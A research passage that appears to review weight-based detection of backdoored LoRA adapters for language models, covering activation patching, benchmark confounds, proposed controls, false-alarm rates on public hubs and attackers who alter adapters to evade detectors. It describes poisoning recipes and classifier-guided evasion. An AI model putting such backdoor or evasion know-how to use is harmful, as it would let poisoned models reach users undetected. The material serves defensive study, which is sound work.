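Lelle also used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another, to find where the backdoor acts. The experiment used one clean adapter and one trained on 25 poisoned examples. Lelle ran the clean adapter on 30 malicious prompts that contained the trigger and saved the outputs of one type of matrix in four neighbouring layers. Lelle then ran the poisoned adapter on the same prompts, replacing its outputs from those matrices with the saved ones. If the backdoor depends on the replaced outputs, the attack should fail.

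Without patching, the attack succeeded on 22 of the 30 prompts (73.3%). The model has 28 layers, which gives 25 possible groups of four adjacent layers. Lelle tested every group for the value matrix and for the MLP's gate and down matrices. The gate matrix helps control what passes through the MLP block, and the down matrix writes the block's result back to the residual stream.

| Matrix patched | Lowest attack success | Layers patched | Average over all 25 groups |
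|---|---|---|---|
| Value (attention) | 46.7% | 20–23 | 60.5% |
| Gate (MLP) | 10.0% | 17–20 | 37.1% |
| Down (MLP) | 3.3% | 18–21 | 27.6% |

Patching the down matrix in layers 18 to 21 almost eliminated the attack, leaving one success in 30. Patching the value matrix had a much smaller effect. In the most sensitive layers, it stopped eight attacks that had worked. The gate matrix grew more than the down matrix during poisoned training but mattered less here, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance.

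Patching shows where the backdoor's signal passes, but it doesn't identify the weights that produce it. Replacing the output of a later MLP block could stop the attack even if changed attention weights in an early layer recognized the trigger. Attention still plays a part, because only attention can carry information from the trigger to the position where the model writes its answer. But the clean adapter also received the trigger, so its value outputs still carried that information. The patching therefore suggests that the poisoned adapter's own changes to the value outputs are largely unnecessary, at least within any four layers. Swapping the adapter weights themselves, one type of matrix at a time, would show more directly which ones hold the backdoor.

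PEFTGuard, WSD and Z-PEFT read only attention weights, so they may be worse at detecting backdoors in adapters that also change the MLP matrices, because the backdoor may leave a fainter trace in attention. In Lelle's adapters, the query and value matrices, which Z-PEFT reads, grew by only 0.9% and 0.4%. The three detectors' test results and the large role of the value matrix in Z-PEFT's attributions don't rule out this weakness. Nearly all the adapters in those tests change only attention matrices, so the backdoor has to be in those matrices.

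The patching evidence comes from a single pair of adapters for one small model. Lelle did not repeat the patching on Qwen 2.5 7B, but found that the up matrix, the third in the MLP block, grew most there. The MLP matrices as a group again grew more than the attention matrices, though the gap was narrower than on the smaller model.

### Detection of backdoors that rarely work

A classifier might also respond to the poisoned training data, whether or not the adapter learned a working backdoor. PADBench's AdaLoRA adapters make this plausible. Their average attack success rate is only 11.2%, yet PEFTGuard classified them all correctly when it had trained on similar adapters. With an average that low, at most 22% of the backdoored adapters can succeed on half or more of the triggered prompts. Some of those successes may not come from the backdoor, since benign adapters might also produce toxic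 text on the same prompts. Sun and colleagues do not report how often they do.

Across PADBench, stronger backdoors are not easier to detect. The table gives closed-world accuracies for seven Llama-2-7B settings, with a separate PEFTGuard classifier for each and one Z-PEFT classifier for all of them:

| Setting | Average attack success | PEFTGuard | Z-PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-backdoors-hard, AdaLoRA | 11.2% | 100% | 100% |
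| toxic-backdoors-hard, LoRA+ | 64.4% | 100% | 100% |
| toxic-backdoors-hard, LoRA, rank 256 | 92.6% | 100% | 100% |
| AG News, StyleBkd | 92.7% | 100% | 100% |
| AG News, InsertSent | 96.9% | 98.3% | 92% |
| IMDB, Syntactic | 98.7% | 99.0% | 94% |
| SQuAD, InsertSent | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |

Success rates for producing toxic text and for producing a wrong label are not strictly comparable. Still, if the classifiers measured how well a backdoor works, the AdaLoRA adapters should have been the hardest to detect.

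Lelle's results also support this. On the two Qwen models, the norm statistic described earlier was sometimes high for adapters without a working backdoor and sometimes normal for adapters with one.

Sun and colleagues want PEFTGuard to flag weak backdoors. They argue that an adapter made to produce toxic text is still a risk if it does so only occasionally, so they included adapters of varying strength. A hub would probably want to know about failed attempts too. But this means PADBench labels adapters by how they were trained rather than how they behave, and a classifier can match those labels by detecting the effects of anything unusual in the training data.

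The classifiers may also be detecting damage from crude backdoor training that is unrelated to the trigger. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that simple techniques often did so much damage that nobody would deploy the model. For example, the backdoored models were much more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. If so, a more careful attacker could avoid detection by not causing this damage.

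### Differences between the clean and poisoned training data

Sun and colleagues say they sampled the benign and backdoored training sets from the original task data. Both toxic datasets derive from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, but the researchers do not specify which text they used for the benign adapters in these settings. It was probably either ordinary Alpaca data or the trigger-free examples in the toxic datasets. Either way, the benign adapters would have been trained on few or no toxic answers.

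The backdoored adapters therefore probably differ from the benign ones in three ways: they were trained on toxic answers, they were trained on prompts that contain the trigger, and they learned a link between the two. Only the link is the backdoor, but a classifier could reach 100% accuracy by detecting just the effect of training on toxic answers.

The AG News adapters have no toxic text, but the training data of the backdoored and clean adapters differ in other ways. If all the poisoned examples come from other topics, a 5% poisoning rate raises the share labelled "World" from about 25% to 30%. The poisoned examples also have wrong labels, and for the Syntactic and StyleBkd attacks a language model rewrote their text. In the transfer tests, classifiers trained on one attack usually ranked the others better than chance, so they can't be recognizing only one trigger's wording. They could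 still be detecting the wrong labels or the extra "World" examples, since all four attacks share both.

Z-PEFT transferred poorly to toxic-backdoors-alpaca, although it had trained on many adapters from toxic-backdoors-hard. This counts against toxic text as a complete explanation, because Z-PEFT should have transferred better if toxic answers left the same trace in every adapter.

### Training data leave a trace in adapter weights

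Studies of image generators show that adapter weights can reveal a good deal about their training data. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* reports an experiment on 957 harmless adapters trained on seven kinds of subject, including faces, birds, scenes and textures. A simple classifier identified the subject from each layer's strongest output direction, with an average AUC of 0.976. With only the eight largest singular values per layer, the AUC was still 0.959.

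Judging by the second figure, singular values alone can distinguish kinds of training data, at least in image generators. WSD and Z-PEFT could therefore still rely on such differences, even though they discard the directions. If WSD's benign and backdoored adapters learned different mixes of tasks, that difference could also show up in the singular values.

The image classifier partly learned the source of the pictures. A bird detector trained on birds from two datasets had an AUC of 0.957, but when it trained on only one and had to recognize birds from the other, its AUC was 0.77 or 0.85. Both subject and source seem to have left a trace in the weights. Attempts to predict an adapter's rank, learning rate or optimizer from the strongest directions scored between 0.43 and 0.55, so the training recipe did not leave a clear trace there. Rank directly affects spectral features, but it is fixed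 within each PADBench setting, so it can't explain the high closed-world scores.

When faces made up only 5% to 10% of an adapter's training images, a classifier could still distinguish it from adapters trained without faces, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88. None of the adapters had a trigger. PADBench's poisoning rate is 5%, so its backdoored adapters might be detectable even if they had learned no link between trigger and response. Language models could behave differently, and no one appears to have run the equivalent test on them.

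A further experiment came closer to isolating the trigger by comparing 60 adapters that learned an age group openly with 60 that learned it only behind the trigger phrase "sks person". The strongest directions separated the two groups perfectly. Both groups learned about age, so the subject alone cannot explain the result. But the second group also trained on extra harmless images, meant to preserve its normal behaviour, so the separation could reflect those images rather than the trigger.

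### Controls that could settle the question

None of the three detectors' papers reports a test on adapters that have some features of a backdoor but are not backdoored. A researcher could make them with PADBench's usual recipe by altering 5% of the training examples in other ways:

| Change to 5% of the examples | What a flag would suggest the detector responds to |
|---|---|
| Add the trigger and keep the normal answer | unusual text in the prompt |
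| Give toxic answers at random, without a trigger | toxic training text |
| Add the trigger to half and toxic answers to the other half | both ingredients, without the link |
| Add the trigger and always give the same harmless answer | any trigger rule, harmful or not |

The third control is the most informative because it lacks only the link between the trigger and the toxic answers. For a fair comparison, its training data should contain as much toxic text and trigger text as the backdoored adapters' data, which would mean altering 10% of the examples instead of 5%. For AG News, wrong labels would replace the toxic answers.

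If detectors flagged the fourth control, that would support the hypothesis that they respond to narrow rules. It would also be a practical problem, because trigger words have ordinary uses. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* found that 12.4% of 13,224 image adapters with detailed training records used a rare trigger word, a common way to call up a subject the adapter has learned.

If an existing detector flagged these controls, the next step would be to add them to its training set as benign examples and retrain it. If the retrained detector still caught real backdoors, it would have to be using the link between trigger and response. If it no longer caught them, its earlier accuracy probably came from the data.

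Two other tests need no new adapters. The first would check whether PEFTGuard's or Z-PEFT's scores rise with the attack success rate among backdoored adapters from the same setting. Sun and colleagues measured those rates for toxic-backdoors-hard and found that they vary widely. A strong relationship would suggest that the scores reflect the working backdoor, while no relationship would suggest that they reflect the training data. The second would use the public collection of 360 adapters mentioned earlier, in which some backdoors produce toxic text and others make the model refuse to answer. If a detector trained only on the toxic backdoors also caught the refusal ones, it could not be relying on traces of toxic training text to catch them.

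## Screening a public hub: false alarms, adaptive attackers and cost

More than half of the adapters in PADBench have a backdoor. On a public hub, the share is presumably tiny and the number of adapters is much larger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* puts the number in the hundreds of thousands for sites such as Hugging Face. Both differences make false alarms a bigger problem on a hub than in a laboratory test.

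### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are backdoored. A detector that flags all 100, along with 2% of the 99,900 benign adapters, raises 1,998 false alarms. Only about 5% of its 2,098 flags are correct.

In general, the share of flags that are right is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of adapters with a backdoor, R is the recall (the share of backdoored adapters that the detector flags) and F is the false-alarm rate. The next table keeps the 100 backdoored adapters and the perfect recall, and changes only F:

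| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 5,794 | 1.7% |
| 2% | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% |

The 2% comes from the abstract of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, which presents the method as practical for screening whole hubs. The 5.8% is a false-alarm rate that a test with no false alarms on 50 benign adapters cannot rule out.

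The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. With a 2% false-alarm rate and perfect recall, about a third of flags would be correct if one adapter in 100 had a backdoor, but only 0.5% would be if one in 10,000 did.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when so few adapters are backdoored. The detector in the example is 98% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

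AUC is easier to apply to a hub. If the hub has 99,900 benign adapters, an average of (1 − AUC) × 99,900 of them score above a given backdoored one. That is about 140 adapters for Z-PEFT's closed-world AUC of 0.9986, about 11,300 for its AUC of 0.887 on an unseen LoRA rank with a mixed training set, and about 36,500 for its AUC of 0.635 on toxic-backdoors-alpaca. Reviewers working down the list from the highest score would soon reach most backdoored adapters in the first case but not in the other two.

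### Proving a low false-alarm rate

For even half of its flags to be correct in this example, a detector needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 benign adapters with no false alarms, by the same calculation that gave the 5.8% bound. With one false alarm, it takes about 4,740.

PADBench has about 3,900 benign adapters for Llama-2-7B, its largest group. If 80% of them are used for training, 780 remain for testing. A detector that raised no false alarms on those 780 would show, with 95% confidence, only that its false alarm rate is below about 0.38%. Even that bound is optimistic, because the adapters come from few training recipes and so are weaker evidence than 780 independent ones.

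The false-alarm rate on unfamiliar benign adapters is far above 0.1%. In the test by Pitzalis and colleagues that left toxic-backdoors-alpaca out of training, Z-PEFT flagged 36% of the benign adapters and 64% of the backdoored ones. At those rates, screening the hub in the example would produce about 36,000 false alarms and find 64 backdoors. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss more backdoors.

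### How uploaded adapters differ from benchmark adapters

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and drew 40 results at random for each model. They checked whether each adapter's configuration file names exactly the intended base model and whether its weight updates are large enough to have any effect, but they did not look for backdoors.

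| Result | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters sampled | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Loaded successfully | 35 | 27 | 62 |
| Made for another base model | 15 | 26 | 41 |
| Updates close to zero | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Passed both checks | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The published categories don't account for four of the Llama adapters that loaded. The sample also follows the site's search ranking, so it doesn't represent all uploads. Many of the mismatched adapters work well on the model they were made for. Three other samples, for two smaller Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, had pass rates between 7.5% and 12.5%.

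A detector can't score an adapter that won't load. It may give a meaningless score, with no error message, to an adapter made for the wrong base model, because related models often have matrices of the same size. Aharon and colleagues found an adapter whose hub page listed it as compatible with Llama-3.1, although its configuration file named Llama-3. A scanner should therefore read the base model from the file instead of the page, but the uploader can edit both.

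Running the model does not always reveal such a mismatch. On ten short prompts, this adapter changed Llama-3.1's predictions about as much as matched adapters did. The damage appeared only in a longer test, where adding the adapter to a merge of four others lowered the model's score on grade-school maths problems from 61.5% to 38.1%.

Adapters with tiny updates are easier to handle. In one example, the updates had a total Frobenius norm of 0.02, compared with 1.07 to 16.62 for four working adapters, and the adapter didn't change the model's top prediction on any of the ten prompts. Such an update probably can't carry a working backdoor, but a classifier might still flag it because its norm is far outside the range of any training set. A hub could screen these adapters out by norm before scoring, as long as the norm included the constant that scales BA when the model runs.

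*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, from the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest survey of uploaded adapters. It examined 63,288 adapters for image generators on one hosting site. Where the rank was known, at least 88% had rank 32 or lower, while PADBench mostly uses rank 256. Only 13% changed attention matrices alone, whereas nearly all PADBench adapters do. Another 21% changed only feed-forward or projection layers. If adapters for language models were similar, PEFTGuard, WSD and Z-PEFT would have no changed weights to examine in about a fifth of them and could examine only some of the changed weights in most others.

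The survey also found that only 21% of the adapters came with a detailed account of their training, so a hub's operators often couldn't tell which data or settings produced an adapter.

The benchmarks also omit merged adapters. Users often add the weight updates of several adapters together. If one update has singular values 3 and 1, another has 2 and 2, and they act in perpendicular directions, the merged update has the values 3, 2, 2 and 1. The largest value makes up 75% of the total in the first adapter, 50% in the second and 37.5% after merging. Merging therefore changes the spectral features whether or not either adapter has a backdoor. The three detectors appear to have no published tests on merged adapters.

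### No scan of real adapters

No one appears to have published a scan of a real hub using PEFTGuard, WSD or Z-PEFT. All reported results for these detectors come from adapters that researchers made for research. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that PADBench cannot cover every kind of adapter used in practice, and that performance may differ on backdoors not made for a benchmark.

The image survey offers the closest thing to field evidence on how common backdoors are, though this evidence comes from training records rather than weights. Among the 13,224 adapters with detailed records, 22 combined a rare trigger word with extra images meant to preserve normal behaviour. This combination can hide a subject behind a trigger, but it also has innocent uses, and an attacker would be unlikely to leave it in the records.

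A hub could estimate a detector's false-alarm rate without knowing which adapters are backdoored. If backdoors are rare, nearly all flags on a random sample of uploads are false alarms, so the share flagged is close to the false-alarm rate. For example, if a detector flagged 300 of 3,000 random uploads, either almost 10% of the hub was backdoored or the detector raised too many false alarms to be usable at that threshold. The hub could raise the threshold until the detector flagged only as many adapters as its staff could review.

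Such a scan would not measure recall. To measure it, a researcher could add newly made backdoored adapters to the sample, ideally with tasks and settings copied from real uploads, and count how many the detector catches.

Using uploads as the benign reference set is risky because some may be backdoored. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* warns that its detector may do worse in that case, or if the reference adapters don't resemble those it screens. A few undetected backdoors among thousands of uploads would barely change an average, but they would matter more for a threshold set by the few highest scores.

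The image study tested its classifier on adapters unrelated to its training task, a test that the backdoor detectors lack. The classifier learned to tell adapters trained on children's faces from those trained on adults' or youths' faces. The researchers then applied it to 627 adapters for other subjects, such as birds and textures, and it gave none of them a probability above 0.7 for any age group. This supports a rate of confident mistakes below 0.5% on such adapters. A similar test for a backdoor detector would use benign adapters for many tasks absent from its training.

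### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker can study a published detector and alter a backdoored adapter before uploading it. Sun and colleagues tested this attack on PEFTGuard, using backdoored film-review adapters for Llama-2-7B.

Random noise never hid an adapter from the classifier, even at levels that damaged the adapter's normal performance. Changes computed using a copy of the classifier were more effective. In one setting, they hid about a third of the adapters, while the backdoors still worked 94% of the time on average and accuracy on ordinary reviews did not fall. Stronger changes hid more adapters, in some cases all of them, but the backdoors then worked less than 50% of the time on average.

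Sun and colleagues conclude that attackers must make considerable sacrifices to evade detection. The averages support this only in part, because the published table does not show whether the adapters that evaded detection still had working backdoors. In the milder setting, backdoors worked 94% of the time on average, so the third of adapters that evaded PEFTGuard must have averaged at least 82%, even if every backdoor it caught worked 100% of the time. This assumes that the 94% average and the evasion rate cover the same adapters. If they do, many of the hidden backdoors worked well.

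An average also understates the threat because an attacker needs only one adapter that escapes detection and works. The attacker can measure each candidate's success rate before choosing which to publish.

However, the test assumed a well-informed attacker, whose copy of the classifier was trained on the same adapters with the same settings as the original. If a hub trained its detector on PADBench, attackers could get the same data because PADBench is public. Training on private adapters would make an accurate copy harder to build, but Sun and colleagues do not report how much this would help. Showing uploaders the detector's score would undo some of the benefit, because an attacker could then keep adjusting an adapter until it passed.

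There is no comparable evidence for the spectral detectors, because neither the WSD papers nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how the detector works. All of them list this as a limitation. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* predicts that disguising the spectral traces would weaken the backdoor, but doesn't measure how much.

The image study shows that a classifier can withstand random noise and still be evaded. Its age classifier's AUC fell only from 0.992 to 0.971 under the strongest random noise, and rescaling the weights or storing them less precisely made almost no difference. But the researchers found two other evasion techniques that were moderately effective, and they withheld the details.

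### Computing time and labelled adapters

Pitzalis and colleagues timed all three detectors on one of their AG News tests, using computers with 56 logical processor cores and about 120 GiB of memory. The last row of the table extrapolates to a hub, assuming the test set had 375 adapters, a number inferred from Z-PEFT's accuracies.

| | PEFTGuard | Z-PEFT | WSD, five-number version |
|---|---|---|---|
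| Training | stopped at 24 hours | 30.7 minutes | 1.45 minutes |
| Scoring the test set | 1.22 hours | 13.6 minutes | 0.67 minutes |
| Scoring 100,000 adapters | about 14 days | about 2.5 days | about 3 hours |

Even PEFTGuard's two weeks on a single machine would be practical for a large hub, which could also split the work among several. The tested adapters had rank 256. Z-PEFT would probably be faster on typical uploads, which have lower rank and therefore smaller matrices A and B to load and process. PEFTGuard would gain less, because it expands every adapter for a given base model into a 4 GiB array, whatever the adapter's rank.

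Computing features took almost all of Z-PEFT's 13.6 minutes, and classification took 1.1 seconds. A hub could store the features for 100,000 Llama-2-7B adapters in about 18 GiB. After someone discovered a new attack, the hub could retrain the classifier and rescore every stored adapter within minutes. PEFTGuard's arrays for the same adapters would fill about 390 TiB, so the hub would have to rebuild them each time.

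Paying people to check flagged adapters would cost more than the computing. If each check takes half an hour, the 1,998 false alarms in the first example would take about 1,000 hours.

The hub would also have to make labelled adapters for each base model, because no detector has been shown to work on a base model it wasn't trained on. WSD uses 500 adapters per model family. For PEFTGuard, 140 were enough, but only for one easy attack. Z-PEFT was trained jointly on 23 settings, which contain about 6,800 adapters, all for Llama-2-7B. At WSD's rate, covering 50 base models would take 25,000 adapters, of which 5,000 would be backdoored.

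There are more base models than there may appear to be. When Aharon and colleagues searched for Mistral v0.3 adapters, nearly all the adapters they found were for other base models, mostly Mistral v0.1 and v0.2. It is unknown whether a detector calibrated on one version works on the next. A hub would probably start by screening adapters for its most popular base models, leaving the rest unscreened.

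### A first filter before tests that run the model

Because false alarms are so common, a flag is better used as a reason to inspect an adapter than as a reason to remove it. A hub could score every adapter by its weights and run the model only with those that score high.

In the example with 100 backdoors and a 2% false-alarm rate, this filter would reduce the number of adapters to test from 100,000 to 2,098. Suppose the second test catches 85% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 2% of benign ones, and that its errors are unrelated to the filter's. It would flag 85 backdoored and about 40 benign adapters, so 68% of the adapters it flags would be backdoored, compared with 5% of those flagged by the filter alone.

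The drawback is that backdoored adapters the filter misses never reach the second test. With Z-PEFT's results on toxic-backdoors-alpaca, the filter would miss 36 of the 100 backdoored adapters and pass on the other 64, along with about 36,000 benign ones. That is better than choosing 36% of the adapters at random, which would include about 36 backdoored ones. But the filter saves much less work when the second test must still run on over a third of the adapters.

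*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* combines the two kinds of test differently, treating an adapter as suspicious if either test flags it. When none of the test prefixes resembled the trigger, the test that runs the model caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters, and the weight statistic caught the rest. This arrangement finds more backdoors than a filter does, but it requires running the model with every adapter and combines the false alarms of both tests. Lelle reports no false alarms, but the comparison included only four clean adapters, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 53%.

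Lelle's test also relies on knowing that a successful attack gets a malicious prompt labelled harmless. An adapter for general conversation has no such fixed wrong answer, so the tester would have to guess both the trigger and the kind of harm. Finding nothing would be weak evidence that the adapter was clean.

There is some evidence that the two approaches make different mistakes, so combining them may help. In the image study, a classifier using the weights identified an adapter's subject with an AUC of 0.976, and one using the model's internal activity scored 0.986. Averaging or joining the two raised the AUC to between 0.993 and 0.995. The task was to recognize subjects such as birds or faces, so the gain may not carry over to backdoors. The study recommends weight screening as one layer of moderation, alongside checks of an adapter's description and checks for known illegal images.

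A user who needs a flagged adapter could also try to clean it. Sun and colleagues tested three cleaning methods on a backdoored film-review adapter, using 5,000 clean reviews. The best, Fine-mixing, blends the model's weights with those of the original base model and then trains on clean data. It cut the attack success rate from 100% to 7.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 96.9% to 96.1%. Cleaning would make a false alarm less harmful to the user, who could keep the adapter. But it requires clean data for the adapter's task, which a hub usually doesn't have, and this test covered only one attack.

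The hub would also need to word a passing result carefully on an adapter's page. If one adapter in 1,000 is backdoored and the detector performs as Z-PEFT did on toxic-backdoors-alpaca, the chance that a passing adapter is backdoored falls only from 0.1% to 0.06%. Labeling the adapter safe might lead users to skip their own checks, even though passing reduces the risk very little.
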